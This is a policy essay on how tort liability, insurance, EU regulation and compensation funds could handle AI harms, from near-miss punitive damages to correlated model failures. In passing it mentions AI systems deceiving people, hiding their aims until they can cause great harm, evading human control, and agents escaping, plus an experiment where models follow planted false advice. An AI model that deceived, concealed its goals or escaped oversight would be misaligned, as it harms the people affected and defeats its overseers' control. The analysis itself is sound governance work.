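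The award depends heavily on the 0.2 percent estimate. A jury that believed 0.02 percent would award $200 million, and one that believed 2 percent would award $20 billion, the developer's entire assets. AI experts' estimates differ by even more than this hundredfold range. Weil would let a jury choose any estimate within the range that a reasonable person should have reached. He also replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and that they have to do it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed.

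His reply is partly right, because a regulator that requires $10 million of testing assumes the risk is large enough to justify it. But a rough estimate is often good enough for that decision, while an error of the same size in a punitive award can bankrupt a company. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system tricked sick people into joining a drug trial may also overestimate the chance that it would have done something far worse.

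### When near misses are rare

Weil's arithmetic works only if a near miss happens. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. A $2 billion award meets this standard if exactly one near miss is certain to happen. If the chance is 10 percent, the developer expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of what it should.

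A court could correct for this by dividing the award by the probability of a near miss. In the 10 percent case, the award would be $20 billion, which is everything the company in the example owns. If the probability were 1 percent, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the judgment-proof problem would return. For a company with Anthropic's $131.7 billion, the correction works as long as the probability is at least about 1.5 percent. The jury would also have to estimate the probability in each case.

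Some dangers probably produce many warnings. For example, criminals who hack with a model are likely to cause a lot of modest damage before anyone disables a power grid. But a model that hides its aims until it can do great harm might produce no warning, and this is one of the outcomes Weil most wants to prevent.

Weil makes a different adjustment, for near misses that a company can prevent without making its system any safer. The developer of the clinical trial system could stop selling it to drug companies, which would prevent another lawsuit of this kind but leave the system just as prone to deceive people elsewhere. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. He wants the formula to give heavy weight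 to this "elasticity", meaning how much the uninsurable risk falls when a company reduces the small harm.

This adjustment should stop developers from paying to eliminate the warnings while leaving the danger in place. It does nothing about dangers that give no warning, and Weil accepts that his framework would not work very well if developers expected near misses to be rare. He therefore looks for support outside the courts. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses compulsory liability insurance and an AI safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages, so that 100 injured people would not collect the whole $2 billion.

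### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that covers a developer's liability pays when the developer's model causes harm, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous the model is. It can charge more for a riskier model, demand particular safeguards, or refuse cover. Weil wants to make cover compulsory, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The developer would then pay for the risk from the day of release, and would have to convince an insurer, which would probably be more cautious than the developer's own managers, that the model is safe enough to cover.

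Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, explains that insurers often simulate how frequently an AI system makes errors before they write a policy, which amounts to an audit of the technology. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, thinks insurance could also strengthen the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny executives cover for personal liability. That would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from putting it in writing.

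However, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy's limit. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. If the chance of a disaster were 0.2 percent, its expected loss on such a policy would be $100,000, whether the disaster cost $50 million or $1 trillion. An insurer with so little at stake will not pay for months of expert testing for biological weapons risks.

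George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that nobody offers it. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Self-insurance might help victims get paid, but it means that an outside insurer no longer checks the model.

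The shortage exists partly because claims can arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year, costing $100 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses depend on the same model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. It must hold enough capital to pay that amount or insure fewer businesses.

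Insurers are also removing AI from the policies companies already have. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. An insurer can file an exclusion without adding it to many policies, so the number of filings overstates how much coverage has changed so far. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions it nor excludes it.

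Insurance policies written specifically for AI also have gaps. Some cover only models that the customer has declared, and only for their declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain, which on a strict reading could exclude every frontier model.

Anthropic told investors in its October filing that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the statement alone proves little, but it agrees with what the insurers say. National Law Review compares AI insurance with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers went from covering cyber losses under policies that didn't mention them, to excluding them, to selling specialised cover. Insurance for ordinary AI errors could well develop in the same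 way, because insurers will collect data on thousands of small claims, but they will have no such data on catastrophes.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar shortage in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover a nuclear power plant for at most $60 million, and companies did not want to risk ruin by building plants. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident and requires it to arrange the money in advance.

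Under the US Price-Anderson Act, compensation for a nuclear accident comes from two layers of funding. Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all large reactors in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the two layers add up to a little over $16 billion. Operators are not liable for harm beyond that total, and Congress decides what to do about it. In return for this limit, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. In 2024, Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

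No accident has yet reached the second layer. The best-known American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Its shared layer is attractive because it gives every operator a financial stake in its competitors' safety. A Lawfare article also proposes "shared residual liability" for frontier AI companies. But the AI pool would be small. Six developers would each have to contribute about $2.7 billion to match the nuclear total of $16 billion, which is only 1.6 percent of a $1 trillion harm.

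Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so it is more important that AI developers bear the cost of the worst outcomes themselves. In his view, the Act makes sense for AI only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

How much a cap weakens deterrence depends on where Congress sets it. For a company with $20 billion, a $16 billion cap would lower the expected bill for the 0.2 percent risk from $40 million to $32 million, which hardly changes the company's incentives. For a company with Anthropic's cash and investments, the same cap would lower the bill from $263 million to $32 million. The cap would weaken liability most for the richest developers, the ones liability can best deter.

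The nuclear industry accepted strict central regulation along with the cap on its liability. Plants need a federal licence, and Weil thinks that after 1974 the rules became so strict that they stifled almost all new development. The Journal reports that some industry officials now want a government backstop for AI liability. If Congress granted one without anything like nuclear licensing, taxpayers would take on the risk and developers would have less reason to reduce it.

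### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, is a small-scale example of a defendant running out of money. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. By the time of the filing, it estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each.

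Lawsuits were only one cause of the company's failure. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, mainly because its income from advertising and subscriptions did not cover the cost of computing power and skilled staff. Google had licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024. The company also faced state and international investigations, copyright complaints, and lawsuits from families, several of which it and Google had settled in January. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported. The published figures do not separate legal costs from other expenses, so it is impossible to say whether the company would have survived without the legal costs.

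The company said it hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it together. On December 2 it announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs, a new company, would buy the app and the business for more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.AI holds. A judge still had to approve both sales at a hearing set for December 7.

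The two bids bring in $44.7 million in cash for all the company's creditors. That could cover the $10 million of ordinary compensation in Weil's clinical trial, but only about 2 percent of the punitive damages.

The company had already lost much of its value. Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the chief executive, and expected to pay them a total of $180 million over three years, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, an article on the Swedish news site Realtid that draws on Reuters reporting. That is nine times what Disney offered for the licence, and it goes to the employees rather than the creditors. Officials from 41 states objected that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders. The judge allowed the sale process to continue but did not approve releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

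In the judgment-proof calculation, a company's assets are fixed, but an AI company's most valuable asset may be its staff, who can leave before a court rules. Some of Character.AI's victims were fortunate that Google, a much richer company, was also a defendant. People harmed by a small developer without such a partner could win in court and still recover very little.

### European fines and orders

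The EU's fines are also capped, and they are no better than damages at deterring a company close to bankruptcy. But an order to restrict or recall a model is equally binding whatever the company owns. A start-up with $50 million and a company with $130 billion would both have to stop selling the model in the EU.

At least in Europe, an order to stop selling a model could also prevent a gamble for resurrection, in which the owners of a failing company take large risks to save it. Another fine would not deter owners who already expect to lose everything, but a ban on sales would stop them from using the model to earn their way out of trouble. An American judge could issue a similar order only if somebody sued.

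However, the Commission has to recognise the danger in time, and unlike an insurer, it loses no money if it misjudges the risk. A recall also cannot retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded or stolen. If a catastrophe happened anyway, European victims would face the same insolvent company as American ones, because fines under the AI Act do not go to victims.

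## Harms that no victim can trace or claim for

A developer that can afford any damages award may still pay nothing, because the victims may not know that its model harmed them, may each have lost too little to sue, or may have no legal claim. Shavell treated the chance that an injurer might not be sued as a reason to regulate, but European regulation also misses some of these harms.

### Harm that nobody can link to a model

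Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim sees that her money is gone but may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Even if she suspects a particular model, she will struggle to prove that it was used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Model developers, application builders, deployers and users also share responsibility, so each can blame the others.

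Statistics may not help a victim prove her claim. An American plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused her loss. Suppose criminals emptied 10,000 bank accounts annually before a developer carelessly released an AI model and 13,000 annually afterwards, taking $5,000 each time. The release caused 3,000 thefts a year, or $15 million of harm, but the chance that it caused any particular theft is only 23 percent, so all 13,000 victims would lose in court. If thefts had instead risen to 25,000, the chance would be 60 percent and every victim could win, so the developer would also pay for 10,000 thefts that would have happened anyway.

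A court could avoid both errors by awarding each of the 13,000 victims 23 percent of her loss, which adds up to the right total of $15 million. Existing exceptions to the usual rule are less generous. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a compensation scheme for radiation exposure that pays when the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm. The bank customers would still get nothing under that standard, because the probability in their case is only 23 percent. Hilbert also supports presuming that a system is defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to prove it took adequate care, which would help a plaintiff who knows which system hurt her.

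Economists usually recommend a tax for harms that nobody can trace. Weil explains that a tax suits climate change because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate, even though nobody can connect a particular storm to a particular power station. He prefers liability for AI because he expects its harms to be more concentrated and traceable. That is probably true when a chatbot injures its user. But the extra bank thefts are about as hard to trace as storm damage, and AI has no equivalent of the ton of carbon dioxide to tax.

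The European rules apply even if the bank customer never finds anything out. A provider that follows the Code must assess before release how much its model would help attackers, and the AI Office can challenge the assessment. However, the Code's cyber category covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and thousands of ordinary thefts might not qualify. The office may not hear about these thefts afterwards either, because model providers typically cannot see harms that arise in a particular deployment (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). An incident without physical damage can also fall outside the Act's reporting duty, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, although the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model.

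### Small losses for many people

Hilbert reports that discrimination in American consumer lending cost Black and Latino borrowers $765 million a year in extra interest. He uses this as an example of harm from algorithms in general, not from frontier models. If five million borrowers shared the extra interest equally, each would lose $153 a year. Few would notice a loss that small, and it would be too little for a lawyer to take the case.

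American courts let people with similar claims sue together in a class action, which works well if one lender applied one formula to everybody. But if hundreds of lenders adapted the same general-purpose model differently, the judge may find that the borrowers' cases differ too much to be heard together. Borrowers in different states may also have claims under different laws.

The EU can act against discrimination without waiting for borrowers to sue. The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a lender's software must meet its own safety requirements, although the Omnibus has delayed many of these. The duties of the underlying model's developer are less certain. The Code tells providers to consider discrimination when they look for systemic risks, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must always assess.

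A provider might also argue that discrimination is not "specific" to the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, conclude that a risk meets this condition only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. They think large-scale discrimination qualifies, mainly because people use advanced models widely, but they concede that evidence on whether these models are more biased is mixed. False statements by chatbots fit the definition less easily, because newer models make fewer of them.

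### Harm that courts do not compensate

Suppose a political group uses a model to send personalised false messages about polling places, and 50,000 people fail to vote. Even if investigators prove which model wrote the messages, nobody has an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, because nobody has suffered an injury or lost property. Weil, who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, calls such harms "legally noncompensable" and accepts that tort law cannot handle them.

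Most purely financial losses, such as shops' lost sales when a payment network fails, belong in the same category. Judges have reason to be cautious, since one failure can cause losses for almost everyone who trades with the people directly affected. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit a company's liability because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair. These limits therefore tend to apply to the failures that spread most widely.

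European law covers elections better. A provider following the Code must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and the Code's description of that risk mentions democratic processes. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess risks to elections. This requirement helps more when the false messages spread on a large social network than when a chatbot sends them privately.

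Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, so a lie that swings an election may not qualify if it has little effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues propose reading "market" broadly enough to include the fundamental rights on which it rests, and eventually deleting the condition. The Code covers financial loss more broadly than American negligence law does, since it lists economic security among the risks to consider. But it covers only what the provider should do to prevent the loss, not compensation for the shops.

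### Harm that crosses borders

An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, uses it to show that even a simple injury raises questions about which country's courts should hear the case and which law they should apply. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is a fairly clear defendant, but it may be a start-up with little money, and the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

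Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that a judgment from a victim's home court is hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in that country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Strict liability in one country could also encourage developers to move to another.

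The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it also covers foreign companies that offer a model in the Union. The Commission can threaten to exclude them from that market, which matters even to a developer with no European assets. The threat has no effect on a developer that does not sell in Europe, even though a criminal abroad could use its model to attack a European hospital. If an American model harms people in Kenya, the Act gives them no compensation, although they may benefit from safeguards the company built for Europe.

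### Releases that speed up rivals

Weil concedes another limit and illustrates it with a hypothetical. Meta publishes a powerful model, Llama 4, for anyone to download. Chinese laboratories learn from it and come closer to the leading companies. Under pressure, OpenAI moves faster, takes less care, and releases a system that causes harm. Meta's release made the harm more likely, but Weil thinks it is not plausible to hold Meta liable, because too many independent decisions lie between the release and the injury. The same could happen if a company kept its model private but published details of its training.

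If one company's release led four rivals to cut their testing, and raised each one's chance of causing a $5 billion accident by half a percentage point, it would add $100 million of expected harm. The releasing company would owe none of it. The rivals would still be liable for their own accidents, which gives them some reason to keep testing. But each might cut testing anyway to win customers from the others. Winning those customers benefits the company much more than society, since most of them would otherwise have bought a similar service elsewhere.

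European rules do not clearly solve this either. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "release and distribution strategies" among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a provider must consider how it releases a model. But the provider is only required to assess risks "stemming from the model", and it could reasonably argue that a competitor's haste is not one of them.

Weil thinks this problem may justify regulating open releases directly. Such a rule would need careful drafting, because publication also spreads safety research. Weil argues that companies already do too little of that research because their competitors can use the results for free.

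### When many users fail together

Suppose 100 banks use the same model to decide when to freeze suspicious payments. If one bank wrongly freezes its customers' accounts for a day, those customers can borrow from friends or use a card from another bank. If an unusual pattern of payments makes the model freeze accounts at all 100, people cannot pay their rent, employers cannot pay wages, and customers have no other bank to turn to. The total harm is much more than 100 times the harm from a single bank's mistake. This is a correlated failure, in which many users depend on the same model, or on similar ones, and fail at the same time.

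Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula for the variance of the average error of N models:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one model's errors, and ρ measures how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each trade not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were added. On these figures, ten models together would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent.

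Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, and that having the same developer made no significant difference. But they compared only 21 pairs, so they could easily have missed a difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found greater similarity among models from the same company. Both studies indicate, however, that buying from different companies does not guarantee independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

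Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market. With accurate information, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. But when all of them read the same false commentary, which said the displayed value overstated the asset's worth by 25 to 30 percent, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment tested how readily they follow false advice as well as how similarly they behave. The market was simple, with only one asset, and the researchers leave open whether the same thing happens in other fields.

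Shared models also have advantages. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that many algorithms give better information than one, provided that the one is no better than any of the others. If the best fraud detector catches twice as many thefts as its competitors, making half the banks use a competitor would halve the number of thefts those banks catch every day, to protect against a failure that might never happen.

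A court would have trouble seeing the whole of the banks' failure, because one customer's lawsuit would concern only a one-day delay and a small, purely financial loss. Her bank could say that it sensibly chose the most accurate model available, and the developer could say that the model's error rate was low. Both might be right. The harm came from 100 sensible choices of the same model, and no one would be liable in negligence for that combination. A class action could add up the customers' losses, but it would not make anyone's choice careless.

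The European regime addresses this problem somewhat better. Under the Code, providers are to consider how many businesses use a model and how it interacts with other AI systems. The banks' supplier might therefore release updates to a few banks at a time, so that a fault would show before it reached all of them. But the supplier can't know whether a competitor's model would fail on the same day, and neither company's tests would reveal it. The AI Office receives reports from many providers and could look for common weaknesses, but the AI Act's duties and powers concern individual models. The office can restrict a model that poses a serious systemic risk, but it has no clear power to tell banks not to all rely on the same model.

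### Supervising the industry as a whole

Bank regulators faced a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own. They have since added "macroprudential" rules, which deal with risks that build up across the financial system. For example, banks must hold more capital during credit booms, and the largest banks must meet stricter standards.

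*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for frontier developers. Companies and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would look for patterns that no single company could see. If the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two companies within one reporting period, the clearinghouse would treat it as a sign of a shared weakness and alert specialist teams.

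Each model would also receive a score, C × A × R, where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R would range from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. A model with C of 10²⁶, A of 0.5 and R of 0.2 would score 10²⁵. If its developer raised R to 0.4 by connecting it to more systems, the score would double. A higher score would require more testing, more independent audits or tighter isolation from networks. Requirements would also rise for everyone when capabilities advanced unusually fast, which could slow the race that one company's release sets off.

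The proposal would at first cover only the systems that developers use internally, so it would not yet help the 100 banks. It would start as a voluntary pilot, and Mehta acknowledges that the American agencies suggested for the job have no power to demand the reports. The comparison with banking also has limits. A bank's capital appears in accounts that an auditor can check, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's autonomy or reach. A central bank can lend money to stop a panic, while no institution could do the equivalent once a dangerous model had spread.

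In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve system economists writing in their own names, argue that regulators must limit banks' dependence on any one model beforehand, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. Their mathematics supports this for irreversible harm, assuming that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time. A bank can often reverse a wrongly frozen payment, so monitoring would be more useful there. The finding that capable models err together also suggests that limiting each supplier's market share might reduce the risk less than regulators hoped.

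### Compensation funds

A fund could pay victims who cannot prove which company harmed them. American vaccine makers pay a tax on every dose into a compensation fund, and rules about which injuries to attribute to vaccines make claims easier. Hilbert reports that about 60 percent of the fund's awards come from settlements without a government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. AI developers could similarly pay a levy into a fund, and a bank customer would have to show only that she had suffered a kind of theft commonly committed with the help of AI models.

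Compensation funds can also work across borders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up schemes that compensated people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts. For nuclear accidents in much of Europe, the Paris Convention makes the plant's operator liable regardless of fault and provides three layers of funding. According to Tran, these are at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. Victims do not have to work out whom to sue or where, because they claim against the operator in the courts of the country where the accident happened.

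An AI version would be harder to organise. A nuclear plant has one obvious operator, but a harmful chatbot may involve a developer in one country, a start-up in another and a user in a third. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Tran doubts that the United States and China would cooperate easily while they compete over AI, and a fund without them would leave out most frontier developers. It is also unclear why taxpayers should back an industry that keeps its profits.

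A fund compensates people better than it deters companies. Suppose six developers share its costs equally, and one could spend $50 million on a safeguard that prevents $90 million of claims. Its contribution would fall by only $15 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. A levy that rose with the danger of each company's models would restore some of the incentive, but the fund would need a reliable risk score, and Mehta's score is only a proposal. No country has tried macroprudential supervision or a compensation fund of this kind for frontier AI.

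## Who finds out about the risk

Courts, insurers and regulators all need to know how dangerous a model is, and the company that built it usually knows far more than they do. It has the test results, the records of what users do with the model, and many of the people who can interpret them. Ramakrishnan writes that society relies to an extraordinary degree on the developers themselves to understand the risks of frontier AI. Nobody yet has a good understanding of some of the worst risks, such as a model evading human control, and he thinks learning more about them may be the most urgent task of AI governance.

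### What a lawsuit can bring out

A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has good reason to search a company's files thoroughly in discovery. Expert witnesses then explain to the jury what a careful developer would have noticed.

This information can cost a company more than the damages do. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, describe four conditions for bad news to drive customers away, and a lawsuit can help meet all of them. Somebody has to reveal the news, the media have to spread it, people have to trust the source, and they have to conclude that the company is at fault.

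The suits against OpenAI have already publicised some damaging claims. The Raine family alleges in its complaint that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by one day, that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly before release. The family filed the complaint before discovery began, so its lawyers must have had another source for these allegations. The case therefore shows that a lawsuit can spread information, but it does not yet show that discovery can obtain information from a frontier developer.

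Even with the documents, a plaintiff may struggle to find an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier companies founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and that some probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. The few people best able to testify against a developer could therefore lose money or access to models by doing so.

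The public may also never see what the lawyers find. Judges can issue protective orders that keep documents confidential, and companies can make secrecy a condition of a settlement. Jacob and Shapira want judges to consider the public value of the information before they allow either.

### Evidence from car recalls

Lawsuits have helped to expose dangerous cars. Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, studied recalls involving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator. Recalls that followed litigation were on average four times larger than others and mostly involved more dangerous defects, according to a summary in *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019) by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns to protect people's right to sue.

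The size of these recalls is weak evidence by itself. Lawyers prefer cases with many victims and serious injuries, so the recalls that follow their suits would probably be larger even if the suits had no influence. The histories of particular defects are stronger evidence. The study's cases include General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags. According to its summary, lawsuits uncovered defects that regulators, the public and sometimes even the manufacturers had not known about or had underestimated.

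The Takata case also shows how a regulator can miss a danger. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the airbags in November 2009, but examined only the scope and timing of two earlier recalls and closed the inquiry six months later. It did not start investigating the defect itself until June 2014, a delay that the Senate Commerce Committee criticised. Internal emails suggested that Takata had meanwhile halted its global safety audits to save money.

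Lawsuits can expose a car defect in time to prevent further deaths because the defect injures people one at a time. The same could be true of a chatbot that encourages suicide, but a lawsuit over an engineered pandemic would come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

### Does negligence reveal more than strict liability?

In the 1990s, doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability in malpractice cases, even though this would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira think the doctors feared for their reputations more than their money. Insurance pays the damages, but it can't restore a surgeon's reputation after a court finds the surgeon careless.

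A strict liability trial mainly establishes what caused the harm. A negligence trial also examines what the defendant could have done differently and how it compares with its competitors, so outsiders learn much more about whether to trust it in future. Lando's *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule* similarly argues that under strict liability, victims have little incentive to bring forward information about an injurer's conduct.

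Ramakrishnan accepts the argument but doubts that the difference is large. Evidence of shocking behaviour raises punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, so plaintiffs have a reason to look for it even when they don't need it to win. He cites the detailed allegations against OpenAI as support. But those plaintiffs also sued for negligence, so they needed evidence of carelessness anyway, and their complaints are weak evidence of what lawyers would do under strict liability alone.

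His own malfunction doctrine, which would let some plaintiffs reach a jury without separate proof of carelessness, would probably reduce the amount of information too. He would accept this because he thinks it is unfair to make a person with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

The threat of a lawsuit can also stop a company from looking for problems. A test that finds a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that the model can cause harm. It also proves that the company knew about the danger, which can expose the company to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of any liability system for frontier AI.

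Suppose a test has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that would cost $60 million to fix. If the flaw stays in the model, the expected harm is $100 million, but many victims will not sue, so the company expects to pay only $40 million. If plaintiffs can show that the company knew about the flaw, the company expects to pay another $80 million in punitive damages.

A company that skips the test has an expected bill of $4 million, which is 10 percent of $40 million. A company that runs the test and finds the flaw will fix it, because $60 million is less than $120 million. Its expected bill is $6 million plus the cost of the test, so it saves money by not testing. For society, the test would prevent $10 million of expected harm for $6 million in expected repairs, so it would be worthwhile if it cost less than $4 million.

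The result depends on how expensive the repair is. If the company could fix the flaw for $10 million, testing would lower its expected bill from $4 million to $1 million, and it would pay up to $3 million for the test. The disincentive to test is therefore strongest for dangers that a company can remove only at great cost, for example by withholding a finished model. Many systemic risks are probably of this kind.

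Ignorance is not a complete defence in court. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. But a plaintiff who says that a developer should have known about a danger has to show what a proper test would have found, even if no one ran the test and there are no results to cite.

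Strict liability wouldn't solve this. Ramakrishnan argues that it could even make the problem worse, because a company that can't defend itself by proving it was careful has more to lose from evidence that its model caused harm. In his example, a company is choosing how to release a model. If customers use the model on the company's servers, the company may have logs of a criminal using it in an attack. If the company publishes the model for download, there may be no logs, and the victims may be unable to prove anything. The need to prove causation gives the company a reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, a jury could at least find that choice careless.

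Legislators could make it more expensive for companies not to investigate risks. Ramakrishnan suggests, among other changes, extra damages when a company injures someone and had not hired independent experts to investigate risks of that kind. If this added $80 million to the damages owed by the company that skipped the test, its expected cost would rise from $4 million to $12 million, and it would pay up to $6 million for the test. He doubts that such changes would be enough, partly because extra damages matter little to a company that a catastrophe has already bankrupted.

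### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the evidence that lawsuits discourage investigation comes from arguments about incentives and lawyers who defend companies. Morgan Lewis (2025) warns carmakers that plaintiffs increasingly build class actions on the companies' own recall documents, and that even a voluntary recall can lead to a suit. The firm advises them to coordinate what their legal, compliance and technical teams write. Alston & Bird (2015) feared that such suits would make manufacturers less open with NHTSA, although a court had just ruled that General Motors did not lose its legal privilege by giving the agency recall information.

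Other defence lawyers see an advantage in openness. According to IADC's *The Intersection Between Product Compliance and Product Liability*, a prompt and well-managed recall can help defeat a class action. Frontier developers also publish some unflattering test results, and both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped. The fear of lawsuits therefore does not silence companies completely, but nobody can tell how many tests they decided not to run.

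In some industries, the law limits the use of safety reports in court. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an air accident from lawsuits for damages, but allows its investigators' factual findings as evidence. Similarly, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain confidential hospital analyses of medical errors, but a patient's lawyer can still obtain her medical record.

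Pilots and other aviation workers can also report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. The system has received well over a million reports, but the total does not show how many people would have reported without these protections. Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in safety because their own lives are at risk.

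A rule for AI could let plaintiffs see a model's logs and test results but not the company's later analysis of what went wrong. That might encourage companies to analyze failures more honestly, but it could also hide the best evidence that a company had understood a danger and released the model anyway.

### What a regulator can demand

A regulator can require a company to test for a risk, so the company can't choose to stay ignorant of it. The European Code of Practice requires such tests for its four specified risks.

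The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, and learn from complaints. A business that builds on a company's model can complain that the company has broken the Act, and according to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint could lead to an inquiry. If one company made both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT, officials can also interview people and inspect the company's premises.

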